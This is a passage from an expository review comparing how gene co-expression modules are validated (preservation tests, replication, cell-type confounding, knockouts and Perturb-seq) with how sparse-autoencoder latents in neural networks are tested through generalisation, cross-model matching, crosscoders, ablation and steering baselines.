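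They applied the method to the cholesterol genes mentioned earlier, using female mouse liver as the reference. Evidence for preservation was strong in male liver, weaker in fat, and absent in muscle and brain. In fat, nearly all the evidence came from connectivity, so it would not have been detected by measuring density alone. An older measure, the share of members whose nearest neighbour is also a member, was high and almost constant in every tissue, so it could not distinguish liver from brain.

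### Module size and what the scores leave out

Zsummary depends heavily on the number of genes in a module. For example, two modules might both have an average correlation of 0.30 in the new data, where random groups average 0.05. Averages over large groups vary less, so the standard deviation might be 0.05 for random groups of 20 genes and 0.01 for random groups of 300. The small module would then have a Z score of 5 and the large one a Z score of 25, although their genes are equally correlated on average. The higher score is stronger evidence that the correlation isn't due to chance, but it doesn't mean that the larger module is better preserved.

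To compare modules, Langfelder and colleagues rank them on each observed statistic rather than its Z score. A module's median rank is the average of its median density rank and its median connectivity rank, and a lower number means better preservation. The ranking is only relative, so a module can rank first even if none is preserved.

The brain comparison used 18 human and 18 chimpanzee samples, three from each of six brain regions. Of the seven human modules, the yellow module, whose genes are most active in the caudate nucleus, had a median rank of 1. The blue module, whose genes are most active in the cortex, had a median rank of 6. The correlations between pairs of blue genes in humans had a correlation of 0.56 with those in chimpanzees. This was lower than for the yellow module but still highly significant, partly because there are so many blue genes. Langfelder and colleagues conclude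 that modules from the cortex, which differs greatly between the species, are less preserved than those from evolutionarily older regions. With so few samples, this is better evidence about the order of the modules than about whether any one of them is preserved.

In *Cross-species gene modules emerge from a systems biology approach to osteoarthritis*, Mueller, Canty-Laird and colleagues (2017) defined 20 gene modules from 115 samples of rat cartilage cells and tested whether they were preserved in 129 human samples. Thirteen modules had a Zsummary above 5, and those for basic processes such as the cell cycle scored above 10. As a control, they also tested a module of 100 randomly chosen genes, which should not be preserved, and found no evidence that it was.

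But one of the 20 "modules" was made up of all the genes that fitted nowhere else, which were most of the genes in the study, and it also scored as highly preserved. Any large set of genes probably keeps some of its correlations from one dataset to another, and with thousands of genes even a slight resemblance is far beyond chance. A control of 100 genes is too small to reveal this problem, so random groups as large as the largest modules would be a better check.

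A preserved module may also stop being distinct from other modules. Cai, Langfelder and colleagues (2010), in *Is human blood a good surrogate for brain tissue in transcriptional studies?*, tested 64 brain modules in two blood datasets, of 380 and 1,084 samples. Only five were strongly preserved in both, and four of those had more than 400 genes. In blood, the eigengenes of all five had absolute correlations of at least 0.95 with one another, so the five had become one large module. Three of them came from the cortex, where the correlations between their eigengenes ranged from −0.69 to 0.52. Zsummary leaves out measures of separation between modules because they performed badly in Langfelder and colleagues' simulations, so anyone who claims that a group is a distinct unit would have to check that separately.

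Turning the Z scores into p-values also requires assuming that the shuffled values follow a bell curve. In *A Scalable Permutation Approach Reveals Replication and Preservation Patterns of Network Modules*, Ritchie, Watts and colleagues (2016) showed that existing methods gave biased p-values. Their program, NetRep, avoids the assumption by counting how many random groups score at least as high as the real one. Its manual page, *Replication and preservation of network modules across datasets*, recommends at least 1,000 random groups, which NetRep draws by default only from genes measured in both datasets. According to the page, a connectivity statistic means little when all members of a group are about equally correlated, because their order by connectivity is then mostly noise.

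### What survives replication

Replication is good at removing chance findings, but a large enough search will produce some that replicate by chance. In *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, Haider, Wang and colleagues (2014) used data from 70 patients to develop a 36-gene signature for predicting survival, then tested it in four other groups. It predicted survival in three (87, 27 and 102 patients) but not in the fourth (30 patients).

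They then drew over 5 million random sets of 225 genes, each the same size as the original candidate set, and trained a signature on each in the same way. Of the resulting signatures, 1,138 predicted survival in all three groups where the real signature had worked, and none did in the fourth.

At a threshold of 0.05, a useless signature has a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing three independent tests, so about 625 of 5 million useless signatures would pass. Haider and colleagues used corrected p-values, which should let through far fewer, so most of the 1,138 random signatures that passed probably did not pass by chance. A random start can lead to a working signature because the training selects whichever of the 225 genes best predict survival in the same 70 patients. Of the 36 genes in the real signature, 31 were among the 5 per cent that the random runs selected most often. Replication eliminated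 all but about one in 4,400 of the random signatures, but it could not show that any one set of genes was the right one.

The fourth group is weak evidence in either direction. The real signature had a hazard ratio of 1.25 there, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.58 to 2.68. That interval includes 2.23, the combined hazard ratio in the other three groups. With only 30 patients, the test could easily miss a real effect. These patients had also received no additional therapy after surgery, and more of them had high-grade tumours.

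### Cell-type composition, a confounder that replicates

A confounder present in both datasets will also replicate. Proliferation did so in breast cancer, where random signatures predicted survival in a second group of patients too. The mixture of cell types is a more general confounder in tissue samples.

A piece of brain contains neurons and several kinds of supporting cell, in proportions that vary from sample to sample. If pₖ is the share of cell type k in a sample, and cₖ is a gene's usual expression in that type, the expression measured in the whole sample is roughly

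p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₖcₖ

One gene might have an expression of 10 in neurons and 0 in other cells, and another 6 in neurons and 1 in other cells. In samples with 40, 50 and 60 per cent neurons, the first gene measures 4, 5 and 6, and the second measures 3, 3.5 and 4. They correlate perfectly because both are expressed more in neurons, though nothing inside any cell has changed. A researcher could easily mistake this correlation for shared regulation.

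In *Untangling the effects of cellular composition on coexpression analysis*, Farahbod and Pavlidis (2020) measured how much the mix of cell types in a sample affects coexpression. They took marker genes for five major types of brain cell, summarised the markers' variation across tissue samples with principal components, and used these to predict the expression of every other gene. For the median gene, the prediction explained 68 per cent of the variation. Random sets of genes with similar average expression explained significantly less, so the result is not just due to using many predictors. As a control, they fitted the same model to nuclei from a single type of neuron, where the mix cannot vary, and it explained only about 4 per cent of the variation on average.

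Cell-type composition also accounts for many of the clusters. Farahbod and Pavlidis found 69 clusters in the brain tissue data, and those rich in marker genes contained 49 per cent of the strong links between genes. The same genes were closely linked in networks built from other collections of brain tissue. Most are also active in blood and liver but are not closely linked there.

Two networks built from whole brain tissue shared 14 times as many links as expected by chance. For networks built from the nuclei of single cell types, the overlap with the tissue network was mostly no more than twice that expected by chance. Noisier measurements from single nuclei probably explain part of the gap, but the high agreement between tissue datasets clearly does not measure how well they capture regulation inside cells.

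These modules would also pass an enrichment test, because genes for regulating connections between neurons are active mainly in neurons and so vary together when the share of neurons varies. The mix of cell types explained 76 per cent of their variation on average, compared with 61 per cent for genes that remove certain chemical marks from the proteins that package DNA, a job most cells need. A module that reflects only the number of neurons in each sample can therefore be enriched for a sensible function, recur under resampling and replicate in another laboratory's data. Its genes do share a cell type, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that something switches them on together inside the cell.

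Farahbod and Pavlidis tried to remove the effect by subtracting the predicted variation from each gene. For some neuronal clusters, the overlap with single-nucleus networks rose by 24 to 175 per cent, but it did not improve significantly overall. Correction may also remove real regulation that follows cell type. They repeated the main analysis on three sets of blood samples, where composition explained 78, 48 and 43 per cent of the median gene's variation, so the problem is not limited to the brain. It also affects comparisons between patients and healthy people. *Common gene expression signatures in Parkinson's disease* reports that differences in cell types significantly confound the signatures derived from patients' brain tissue.

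The yellow and blue modules in the human and chimpanzee study may be of this kind. The samples came from six regions with different mixtures of cells, and each module is roughly a list of genes most active in certain regions. The modules may be preserved because the regions still differ in similar ways in both species, which would not show that the same regulators control the genes.

### Taking a group of latents to new text

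Preservation testing carries over to neural networks almost unchanged if the network and the SAE stay fixed, because there are then no latents to match. The test has four steps:

1. Find a group of latents that tend to fire together in one corpus, such as news articles, and fix the list of members.
2. Run the same network and SAE on a second corpus, and calculate the correlations between the members' activations.
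3. Measure the group's density and the preservation of its internal pattern.
4. Do the same for at least 1,000 random groups of equal size, whose latents fire about as often as the real members.

Matching for firing rate matters because latents are zero on most tokens. NetRep's manual warns that data with many zeros make three of its seven statistics too low. Firing rates can also change the correlation between two latents even when their relationship has not changed. For example, if latent A fires on 1 per cent of tokens, and latent B fires on 0.1 per cent and only where A does, their correlation is about 0.31 when each latent is treated as either on or off. If B fires on 0.5 per cent of tokens in the second corpus, still only where A does, the correlation rises to about 0.71. It would be safer to report both the correlation and how often each latent fires when the other does.

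The mix of documents in a corpus can confound co-activation between latents, as the mix of cells in a sample confounds co-expression between genes. Suppose a tenth of the documents are legal, and two latents each fire on 10 per cent of the tokens in legal documents and 0.1 per cent elsewhere, independently of each other within each kind of document. Over the whole corpus, they fire together about 8.4 times as often as they would if they were independent overall, and the same will happen in any other corpus with a similar share of legal text. A researcher can check for this by repeating the analysis within legal documents alone, much as Farahbod and Pavlidis looked within single cell types. If the co-activation disappears, the latents fired together because both are more active in legal text, and the result gives no reason to think they belong to one mechanism.

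### Latents on new kinds of data

Single latents also need testing on new data, and results have been mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examines latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. The best latents were right about 80 per cent of the time on the kind of data used to select them, compared with 90 per cent for a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations). Accuracy varied widely on other datasets. Several latents did well on questions about equations, but only a few of the top latents did well on some of the other datasets.

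Good latents often existed for the new data, but the usual selection procedure did not pick them. This resembles weak non-preservation, where the structure is present but the search does not find it. So when one latent fails to replicate, the SAE may still have another latent for the concept.

In other cases the problem is in the latent itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) considers two explanations for why classifiers that use a few SAE latents do badly on shifted data. The first is that some of the latents responded to accidental features of the training set, and the second is that relevant latents stop responding properly when the data change. Removing latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant helped, but the improvement was much smaller than the drop on new data, which favours the second explanation. The test covered only three tasks, all chosen because the classifiers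 had failed on them.

New combinations of familiar concepts can also cause failures. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests this on artificial data with three concepts. The training data contain the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. When the test data included the missing pair, SAEs failed to reconstruct it, even when their training included the true concept values. Sparse coding, which solves a separate small optimisation problem for each input, recovered all three concepts. The failure in this example therefore comes from the SAE's encoder, which must compute its output in a single step. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when there were more concepts than dimensions.

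Researchers should test for misses as well as false alarms. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that a latent can look selective because it stays inactive on unfamiliar inputs, yet miss many examples of its own concept. On a set of everyday photographs, the best combinations of latents reached an F1 of 0.897 for one SAE design and 0.752 for another, compared with 0.998 for a linear classifier on the original activations. The classifier was trained on the labels, so the gap overstates what the SAEs lost.

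Results for images can be better. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), classifiers built on SAE latents did better on shifted images than those built on the original embeddings. Latents can evidently carry over to new data, but each one has to be tested separately.

### Matching units across models

Two separately trained networks have no units in common, so a researcher must match their units before testing whether anything has replicated. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) matched neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They ran all five on the same 100 million tokens and calculated the correlation between each neuron in one model and every neuron in the others.

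The best of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them, and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) were universal. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and about 4.2 per cent in the small GPT-2. Universal neurons tended to have good matches in all four other models. Many also had clear interpretations, such as responding to one letter of the alphabet, to a preceding comma or to medical text.

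Gurnee and colleagues chose five models with the same architecture and training data because these were the most favourable conditions for finding matches. Even so, the low percentage does not show that the models learned different things, because the test counts only matches between individual neurons. Two networks may represent the same property with different combinations of neurons, much as two SAEs can describe the same subspace with different latents. In a follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), over 80 per cent of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, so most of the matches are not short-lived coincidences.

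Other researchers avoid matching units by comparing whole layers, testing whether inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in another. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes that networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual similarity scores rise with network width and depth, even when the representations are no more alike. When the paper corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models still matched in which inputs were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

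*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes how to correct for choosing the best pair of layers when comparing two models. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the best of 1,024 independent chance scores would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. The correction shuffles how inputs are matched between the two models, using the same shuffle for every layer, and then finds the best pair's score. Repeating this many times shows how high the best score gets by chance.

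Shuffling the inputs is still a weak null because it destroys everything the two models have in common, including any tendency to distinguish frequent words from rare ones. Two models that had learned little else could easily agree more than this null predicts. Frequency is a plausible confounder because Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds agree sooner and more reliably in their predictions for frequent tokens and function words, such as "the", than for rare tokens and content words. They measured predictions, not internal structure, but averaging either one over ordinary text gives frequent tokens the most weight. Shuffling only among inputs of similar frequency and grammatical type would be a stricter null.

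### Shared dictionaries are not replications

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one set of latents for several models, or several stages of one model, at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes the design, in which each source has its own encoder and decoder. For two models A and B, it amounts to

z = ReLU(Eᴬxᴬ + Eᴮxᴮ + b)

x̂ᴬ = Dᴬz + cᴬ

x̂ᴮ = Dᴮz + cᴮ

Training reduces the average reconstruction error together with a sparsity penalty summed over both models. Every latent has one activation but two output directions, dᴬ and dᴮ. Researchers commonly classify latents by the relative size of these directions:

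‖dᴮ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models share the latent, and a value near 0 or 1 suggests that only one model has it.

Training can bias this classification in either direction. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders are biased towards shared latents. One remedy is to reserve 10 per cent of the latents for shared content, giving them identical directions in both models and a weaker sparsity penalty, so that more of the others are free to represent differences. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language varies between periods and languages, warns that the sparsity penalty may shrink one of a shared latent's directions and make the latent look specific. Its method trains a null crosscoder of the same size on the same data, and accepts the real one only if it finds at least twice as many specific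 latents as the null. Counts of shared latents also need a null, because the bias towards sharing can inflate them.

Even an unbiased crosscoder would not count as replication, because it uses both models for discovery. The equivalent in genomics is a consensus module, which researchers construct from several datasets together. Langfelder and colleagues used consensus modules to see what their preservation scores look like when preservation is guaranteed, and did not count them as evidence of replication.

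Fixing the dictionary before introducing a new model would come closer to replication. *SharedSAE* (2026), which learns one dictionary for several language models, notes that two earlier shared-dictionary methods cannot adapt a new model to a frozen dictionary. With a frozen dictionary, the researcher could test how well the existing latents describe a model that was not used to learn them. The researcher would still have to train some part of the system to translate the new model's activations, and a flexible translation might succeed with almost any dictionary. Fitting a translation in the same way for a network with random weights would show how much of the success comes from the translation.

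### What counts as an independent sample

Tokens from the same document are correlated, so the adjustment for correlated genes, V = 1 + (m − 1)r, applies to them too. With 1,000 tokens per document and an average correlation of 0.05 between them, V is about 51, so an average over a million tokens is about as precise as one over 20,000 independent tokens. Testing on more documents can make up for this loss, but the results still come from a single training run.

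When the claim is about models in general, the uncertainty in an average has two main sources:

variance of the average = (variance between training runs) / M + (variance between documents) / N

where M is the number of training runs and N is the total number of documents, divided equally among the runs. For example, the strength of a group might have a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs and 0.3 between documents. With one model and 10,000 documents, the standard error is 0.100, and more documents would hardly reduce it. With five models and 100 documents each, it is 0.047, although the total number of documents is 20 times smaller.

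If the claim is only about one model, as in a safety audit of a particular system, differences between training runs don't matter, and new text is the right kind of new sample. Other claims need other samples:

| Claim | What must be new | What could still cause agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The group exists in this model | Documents, preferably of another kind | A similar mixture of subjects in both corpora |
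| This design, trained on this text, tends to learn the group | Training runs with other seeds | Accidental regularities in the shared training text |
| Language models in general learn the group | Models with other designs and other training text | Text that appears in both training sets |

The last claim is the hardest to test, because many language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. Five models from five companies may be less independent than they look, just as five laboratories that all study whole brain tissue will all find the modules that cell composition produces. The models will also inevitably agree to some extent because they process the same test text. Matching units between two networks with random weights would show how much agreement the text alone can produce. Only agreement beyond that level is evidence that the trained models learned the same thing.

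## Testing groups by intervention: gene knockouts and ablations

A group of genes or latents can be enriched, stable and well replicated without having any effect on the cell or network. Those checks all use data from undisturbed cells or networks, which often cannot show what causes what. Suppose genes A and B have a correlation of 0.64. A may drive B, B may drive A, or a third gene that has a correlation of 0.8 with each may drive both. If expression follows a bell curve and nobody has measured the third gene, all three arrangements produce the same distribution of data, so collecting more samples cannot distinguish them. Changing A shows whether it drives B. If it does, raising A by one standard deviation raises B by 0.64 standard deviations; otherwise, B stays the same. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel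 and Velten, 2026) cites theoretical work indicating that interventions make causal structure easier to identify.

Biologists intervene by deleting a gene (a knockout) or by reducing its activity (a knockdown).

### Deleting the predicted regulators of yeast modules

In 2003 a team of computer scientists and geneticists introduced module networks, a method that predicts both which genes belong to each module and what controls them. The team applied the method to 2,355 yeast genes measured 173 times, mostly under stress, and gave it a list of 466 possible regulators. The method produced 50 modules, nearly all with regulators whose expression predicted that of the members. For example, it predicted that the regulator Hap4 switches on a module of 55 genes, mostly for respiration, when nutrients run out. In 30 of the 50 modules, earlier experiments had shown that at least one predicted regulator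 controls some of the members.

The team then tested three little-known regulators, using yeast strains that each lacked one of them. The strains showed no apparent abnormality under normal conditions, so the team put each strain under the conditions in which its missing gene was supposed to matter and compared it with ordinary yeast.

| Deleted gene | Condition | Genes with a marked change | Most affected module | Members that changed |
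|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin82 | Severe heat shock | 281 | Energy and osmotic stress | 8 of 31 |
| Ppt1 | Move to a more dilute medium | 602 | Ribosomal and phosphate metabolism | 8 of 32 |
| Ypl230w | Nutrients running out | 341 | Protein folding | 7 of 23 |

In all three cases, the most affected module was one that the method had assigned to the deleted gene. It had assigned 3 of the 50 modules to Kin82, 7 to Ppt1 and 10 to Ypl230w. If every module were equally likely to be the most affected, the chance of all three matches would be 0.06 × 0.14 × 0.20, or about 1 in 600. This is good evidence for the method, though some modules may respond easily to any disturbance. The evidence for each module is weaker, because at least 70 per cent of its genes did not change markedly. For Ppt1, the enrichment p-value of about 0.009 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction over 50 modules.

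The method also got at least one direction of control wrong. It predicted that Tpk1 activates a module, although earlier work had shown that Tpk1 is a repressor. The team attributed the error to negative feedback, which can make a repressor's expression rise along with that of the genes it represses.

### Knockout mice as a partial ground truth

Knockouts can also supply known structure for comparing biclustering programs. In *Comparison of sparse biclustering algorithms for gene expression datasets*, Nicholls and Wallace used expression data from mice that each lacked one of 106 genes. The data included about three samples per knocked-out gene from each of up to seven tissues. For every knocked-out gene, a good program should find a bicluster that contains the roughly 20 samples lacking that gene and is enriched for genes from the same pathways. They scored each program by the share of knocked-out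 genes for which the bicluster that best matched the knockout samples was enriched for at least one pathway containing the gene.

The best programs reached about 45 per cent. Several of the same programs had near-perfect scores on the usual test, which accepts enrichment in any pathway.

Even 45 per cent may be too high, because the best-matching bicluster can still be a poor match. On the full set of 1,143 samples, the program nsNMF had the highest score for relevant pathways (0.48) but the lowest for grouping samples by their missing gene (0.04 out of 1). In one run, 145 of its 200 biclusters were enriched for the broad pathway "Metabolism", so an unrelated bicluster could easily count as a match for any metabolic gene. Reassigning the knocked-out genes to biclusters at random would show how often this happens. Nicholls and Wallace suggest that differences between tissues masked the effects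 of the knockouts.

### Knocking down thousands of genes

Perturb-seq applies the same idea to thousands of genes in one experiment. Researchers give each cell a guide molecule that silences one gene, pool the cells, and sequence each cell's RNA to learn which guide it received and how it responded. *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (Replogle, Saunders and colleagues, 2022) targeted 9,866 genes in a leukaemia cell line. Among 1,973 genes whose silencing had strong effects, the researchers found 64 groups with similar effects. The effects of silencing two genes from the same protein complex had a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for all pairs. Silencing ten poorly understood genes had effects similar to those of silencing known ribosome genes, and in a separate experiment, nine of the ten disrupted ribosome production when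 silenced.

These groups differ from co-expression modules. Feng, Peets and colleagues (2025) show this in *A genome-scale single-cell CRISPRi map of trans gene regulation*, where they knocked down 7,226 genes in stem cells from 26 donors. Their results form a matrix with a row for each silenced gene and a column for each measured gene. Genes with similar rows have similar effects when silenced, and genes with similar columns respond alike when other genes are silenced. For example, silencing HIF1A or its partner ARNT lowered the expression of the same three genes for breaking down sugar, while silencing VHL, which helps to degrade HIF1A, raised it.

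Co-expression in undisturbed cells was the best predictor of which genes respond alike to perturbations, with a correlation of 0.41. Membership of the same protein complex was the best predictor of which genes have similar effects when perturbed, apart from closeness on the chromosome, which can mean that a guide also silenced a neighbouring gene. A co-expression module is therefore moderate evidence that its genes share regulators, although that correlation accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation. The module is not good evidence that losing one member would have the same effect as losing another. *Single-cell CRISPR screens in vivo map T cell fate regulomes in cancer* groups regulators and targets separately, with 172 perturbed regulators in nine groups and their target genes in four programmes.

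An intervention experiment needs a baseline too. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, used Replogle and colleagues' data to test whether co-expression with a silenced gene predicts which genes will change. The score was the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. Co-expression scored 0.70, but ranking genes by their variance scored 0.88 without using the identity of the silenced gene. Variable genes tend to show a change regardless of the intervention. In a second cell type, the score for co-expression fell from 0.66 to 0.56 when the changed and unchanged genes being compared had similar variance and average expression.

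A knockdown also does not show that one gene controls another directly. *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* points out that the effect may pass through intermediate genes.

### Lesion tests of neuron clusters

Researchers ran similar experiments on neural networks before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became common. Filan and colleagues had divided networks into clusters using only their weights, which left open whether the clusters do anything. In a follow-up, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, silenced each cluster's neurons one layer at a time and measured the drop in image classification accuracy. They compared each of these groups with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, and combined the ranks into

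F = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

where n is the number of groups and pᵢ runs from 0.025, if group i did more damage than all 19 random groups, to 0.975, if it did less than all of them. Chance gives an average of 0.98. The observed values ranged from 1.10 to 2.54 across networks and clustering methods, so an unusual number of groups were important.

The typical group may still have been unimportant. If three of ten groups did more damage than all their random counterparts and the other seven did less, F would be (3 × 3.69 + 7 × 0.025) / 10 = 1.12, which is still above chance. Hod and colleagues therefore also compared average damage. On average, the groups did more damage than random ones in VGG-16, a large image network, but slightly less in ResNet18, another large image network. Their damage was also no more concentrated on particular image classes than the damage from random groups, and was often less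 concentrated. The clustering produced a useful shortlist, but each group on it still had to be tested individually.

### Removing, replacing or amplifying a latent

With an SAE, a researcher can change one latent at a time. Let x be the activation vector, zⱼ the activation of latent j and dⱼ its direction. Setting the latent to a chosen value α changes the vector to

x′ = x + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ

and the rest of the network then runs on x′. If zⱼ is 3, an α of 0 removes the latent by subtracting 3dⱼ. This is zero ablation. Mean ablation sets α to the latent's average, and steering usually sets it to a large value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use an equivalent procedure that edits the SAE's reconstruction and then adds back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, instead compare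 the reconstruction with and without the latent. Comparing an edited reconstruction with the untouched x would be a mistake, because the result would mix the latent's effect with the SAE's reconstruction error.

The researcher should state the predicted effect in advance and also measure side effects. One summary is the specificity ratio, the change in the predicted outputs divided by the change in the others. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that a ratio near 1 cannot be distinguished from general damage. It also warns that a latent may point in exactly the right direction but fail to fire when the feature is present, so matching a planted feature's direction does not guarantee a causal effect.

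Kendiukhov computed such a ratio for the single-cell models discussed earlier, comparing genes that matched a latent's annotation with all other genes. In Geneformer the median ratio was 2.36, and 12 per cent of latents exceeded 10. In scGPT the median was 0.98, and none of the 50 latents tested exceeded 2. Each latent's annotation came from the genes on which it fires most, and removing the latent also changes the activations most on those genes, so the annotation method partly accounts for the Geneformer ratio. A stricter test would compare the annotated genes with other genes on which the latent fires equally strongly. The scGPT result is harder to explain this way, because those latents were also annotated but showed no specific effect.

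The token position at which researchers read latents also matters. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares estimated ablation effects with a probe that reads latents only at the last token. The probe often indicated little or no effect when ablating a latent had one, almost always because the latent fired only on earlier tokens.

### Matched controls

Removing a strongly active latent changes x more than removing a weak one, so a random control should have a similar activation strength. It should also fire about as often, or the comparison may be between a common latent and one that is hardly ever active. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matches each latent that responds to a single token with five random latents of similar strength, and removes them at the same positions in the text. Across 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B,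 removing the single-token latents did more damage, even among the weakest quarter. However, the experiment measured the effect on a particular target token, and a control latent might have done equal damage to other outputs. Heap and colleagues also found latents of this simple kind in randomised networks, so a latent can matter to a model's output without representing anything sophisticated.

The size of an edit to the input matters too. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) studied models of electrical brain signals. Removing the 8–12 Hz alpha band from the input changed the SAE's response 7.33 times as much as removing an equally wide control band. But removing the alpha band also changed the signal far more, and matching the edits for size greatly reduced the difference in response without eliminating it.

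The same comparison works for groups. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) reports that, in a network trained on recordings of neural activity, removing clusters of latents tuned to one orientation of a striped pattern made that orientation much harder to decode and barely affected the others. Removing random clusters of equal size and strength would show how much of this effect depends on the tuning.

### Steering compared with simple baselines

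If an SAE latent represents a concept, amplifying it should push the model's text towards that concept. *AxBench* (2025) tests this on ordinary instructions. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives zero. Steering with SAE latents did worse than simple baselines, and much worse than prompting the model to include the concept.

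Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the labels and settings were partly to blame. They labelled latents by matching when they fire to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best 50 matches among latents that seemed to influence the output, and tuned α separately for each latent. The chosen latents steered almost as well as LoRA, which trains a small adjustment to the model's weights, but not as well as prompting. This shows that some latents are good controls for their concepts. The result is weak evidence about typical latents, because the selection favoured those likely to steer well.

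Results also depend on the task and on how researchers steer. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that steering at constant strength often made the model repeat a single word. When the strength decreased from token to token, steering with a single SAE latent beat steering with a difference of averages on mathematical reasoning and matched it on instruction following. The difference of averages is the average activation on one set of texts minus the average on another, so computing it doesn't require an SAE. A latent that steers no better than this gives little reason to think the SAE has found a special unit.

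Some latents have real effects but make poor steering directions. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent in many contexts and found that the resulting changes in the model's output rarely shared one direction. Latents involved in copying a word from earlier in the text had especially scattered effects, as one would expect if the affected output depends on the word being copied. Failing to steer with such a latent would not show that it has no role, because it was wrong to predict one fixed effect.

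### Using the other checks to choose what to test

Interventions on genes are expensive and imprecise compared with ablations in neural networks. Replogle and colleagues, who kept data from more than 2.5 million cells over three screens, name cost as the main limitation. The median knockdown in their leukaemia cells was 85.5 per cent. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* reports that only 79 per cent of guides in a screen of immune cells significantly reduced their target.

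A biologist may have to rely on statistical checks such as enrichment and replication for most modules, but an interpretability researcher can use these checks to decide what to test by ablation. Stability seems somewhat useful as a filter, since removing stable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions more than removing unstable ones did.

But annotation can be a poor filter. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, by how well they matched known regulatory links between genes. Removing the top 50 hardly changed the model's score for predicting knockdown effects (from 0.704 to 0.701, not significant). Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a tiny but significant drop. Yet the top-ranked heads changed the model's own output 23 times as much as an equal number of random heads did. The top-ranked heads evidently affect the model's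 output, but in ways that have little to do with this prediction task, whose results gene variance largely determines. Testing some randomly chosen latents or heads alongside the selected ones would reveal what a filter misses.

### Backup components and genetic compensation

An ablation with no effect does not prove that a component is irrelevant, because another component may do the same job. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly. It still scores 90 without latent A and 88 without latent B, but only 50 without both. The interaction is

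loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B) = 40 − 0 − 2 = 38 points

and single ablations would have missed nearly all of it.

Cells have backups too, and they can also adjust after losing a gene (genetic compensation). Replogle and colleagues measured their main screen eight days after introducing the guides, which leaves time for such changes. Only 31 per cent of knockdowns had a detectable effect on overall expression, compared with 2 per cent of controls. Compensation is one possible reason the other knockdowns showed no effect, along with incomplete knockdown, too few cells and genes that matter only under other conditions. Feng and colleagues describe another form of buffering, in which cells break down surplus proteins that have not joined a complex, so a change in RNA may not change the amount of working protein.

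According to *CRISPR‐Cas9 and precision editing technologies linking functional genomics to clinical translation*, edits to the wrong gene and general stress can also produce an effect, so a reliable conclusion usually requires a rescue experiment, a corrected gene or genetically matched controls. Neural networks avoid some of these problems because their weights stay fixed and cannot adapt over days. But later layers still respond to the altered input, and other components may already carry the same information.

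Testing every pair of latents for backups is impractical even in a network, because an SAE with 73,728 latents has about 2.7 billion pairs. A group of 50 has only 1,225. *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells* reports that genetic interactions tend to be concentrated within functional modules and are extremely rare between genes in unrelated modules. If latents behave similarly, groups that fire together would be a good place to start testing, even when none of their members has an effect alone.

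### Unnatural activations and the wrong unit

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no real input produces. Zero is a normal value for a latent that is inactive on most tokens, but removing 50 related latents at once may create a combination that never occurs on real inputs. Steering is riskier because it often holds a latent at a high value on every token, which may explain Xie's repetitive outputs. An extreme push can also hide a real effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a check in which a latent pointed the opposite way from its feature. Pushing the latent up drove the output into a range that the model cuts off at zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0. Researchers can reduce these risks by using values the latent takes on real inputs and by testing both directions.

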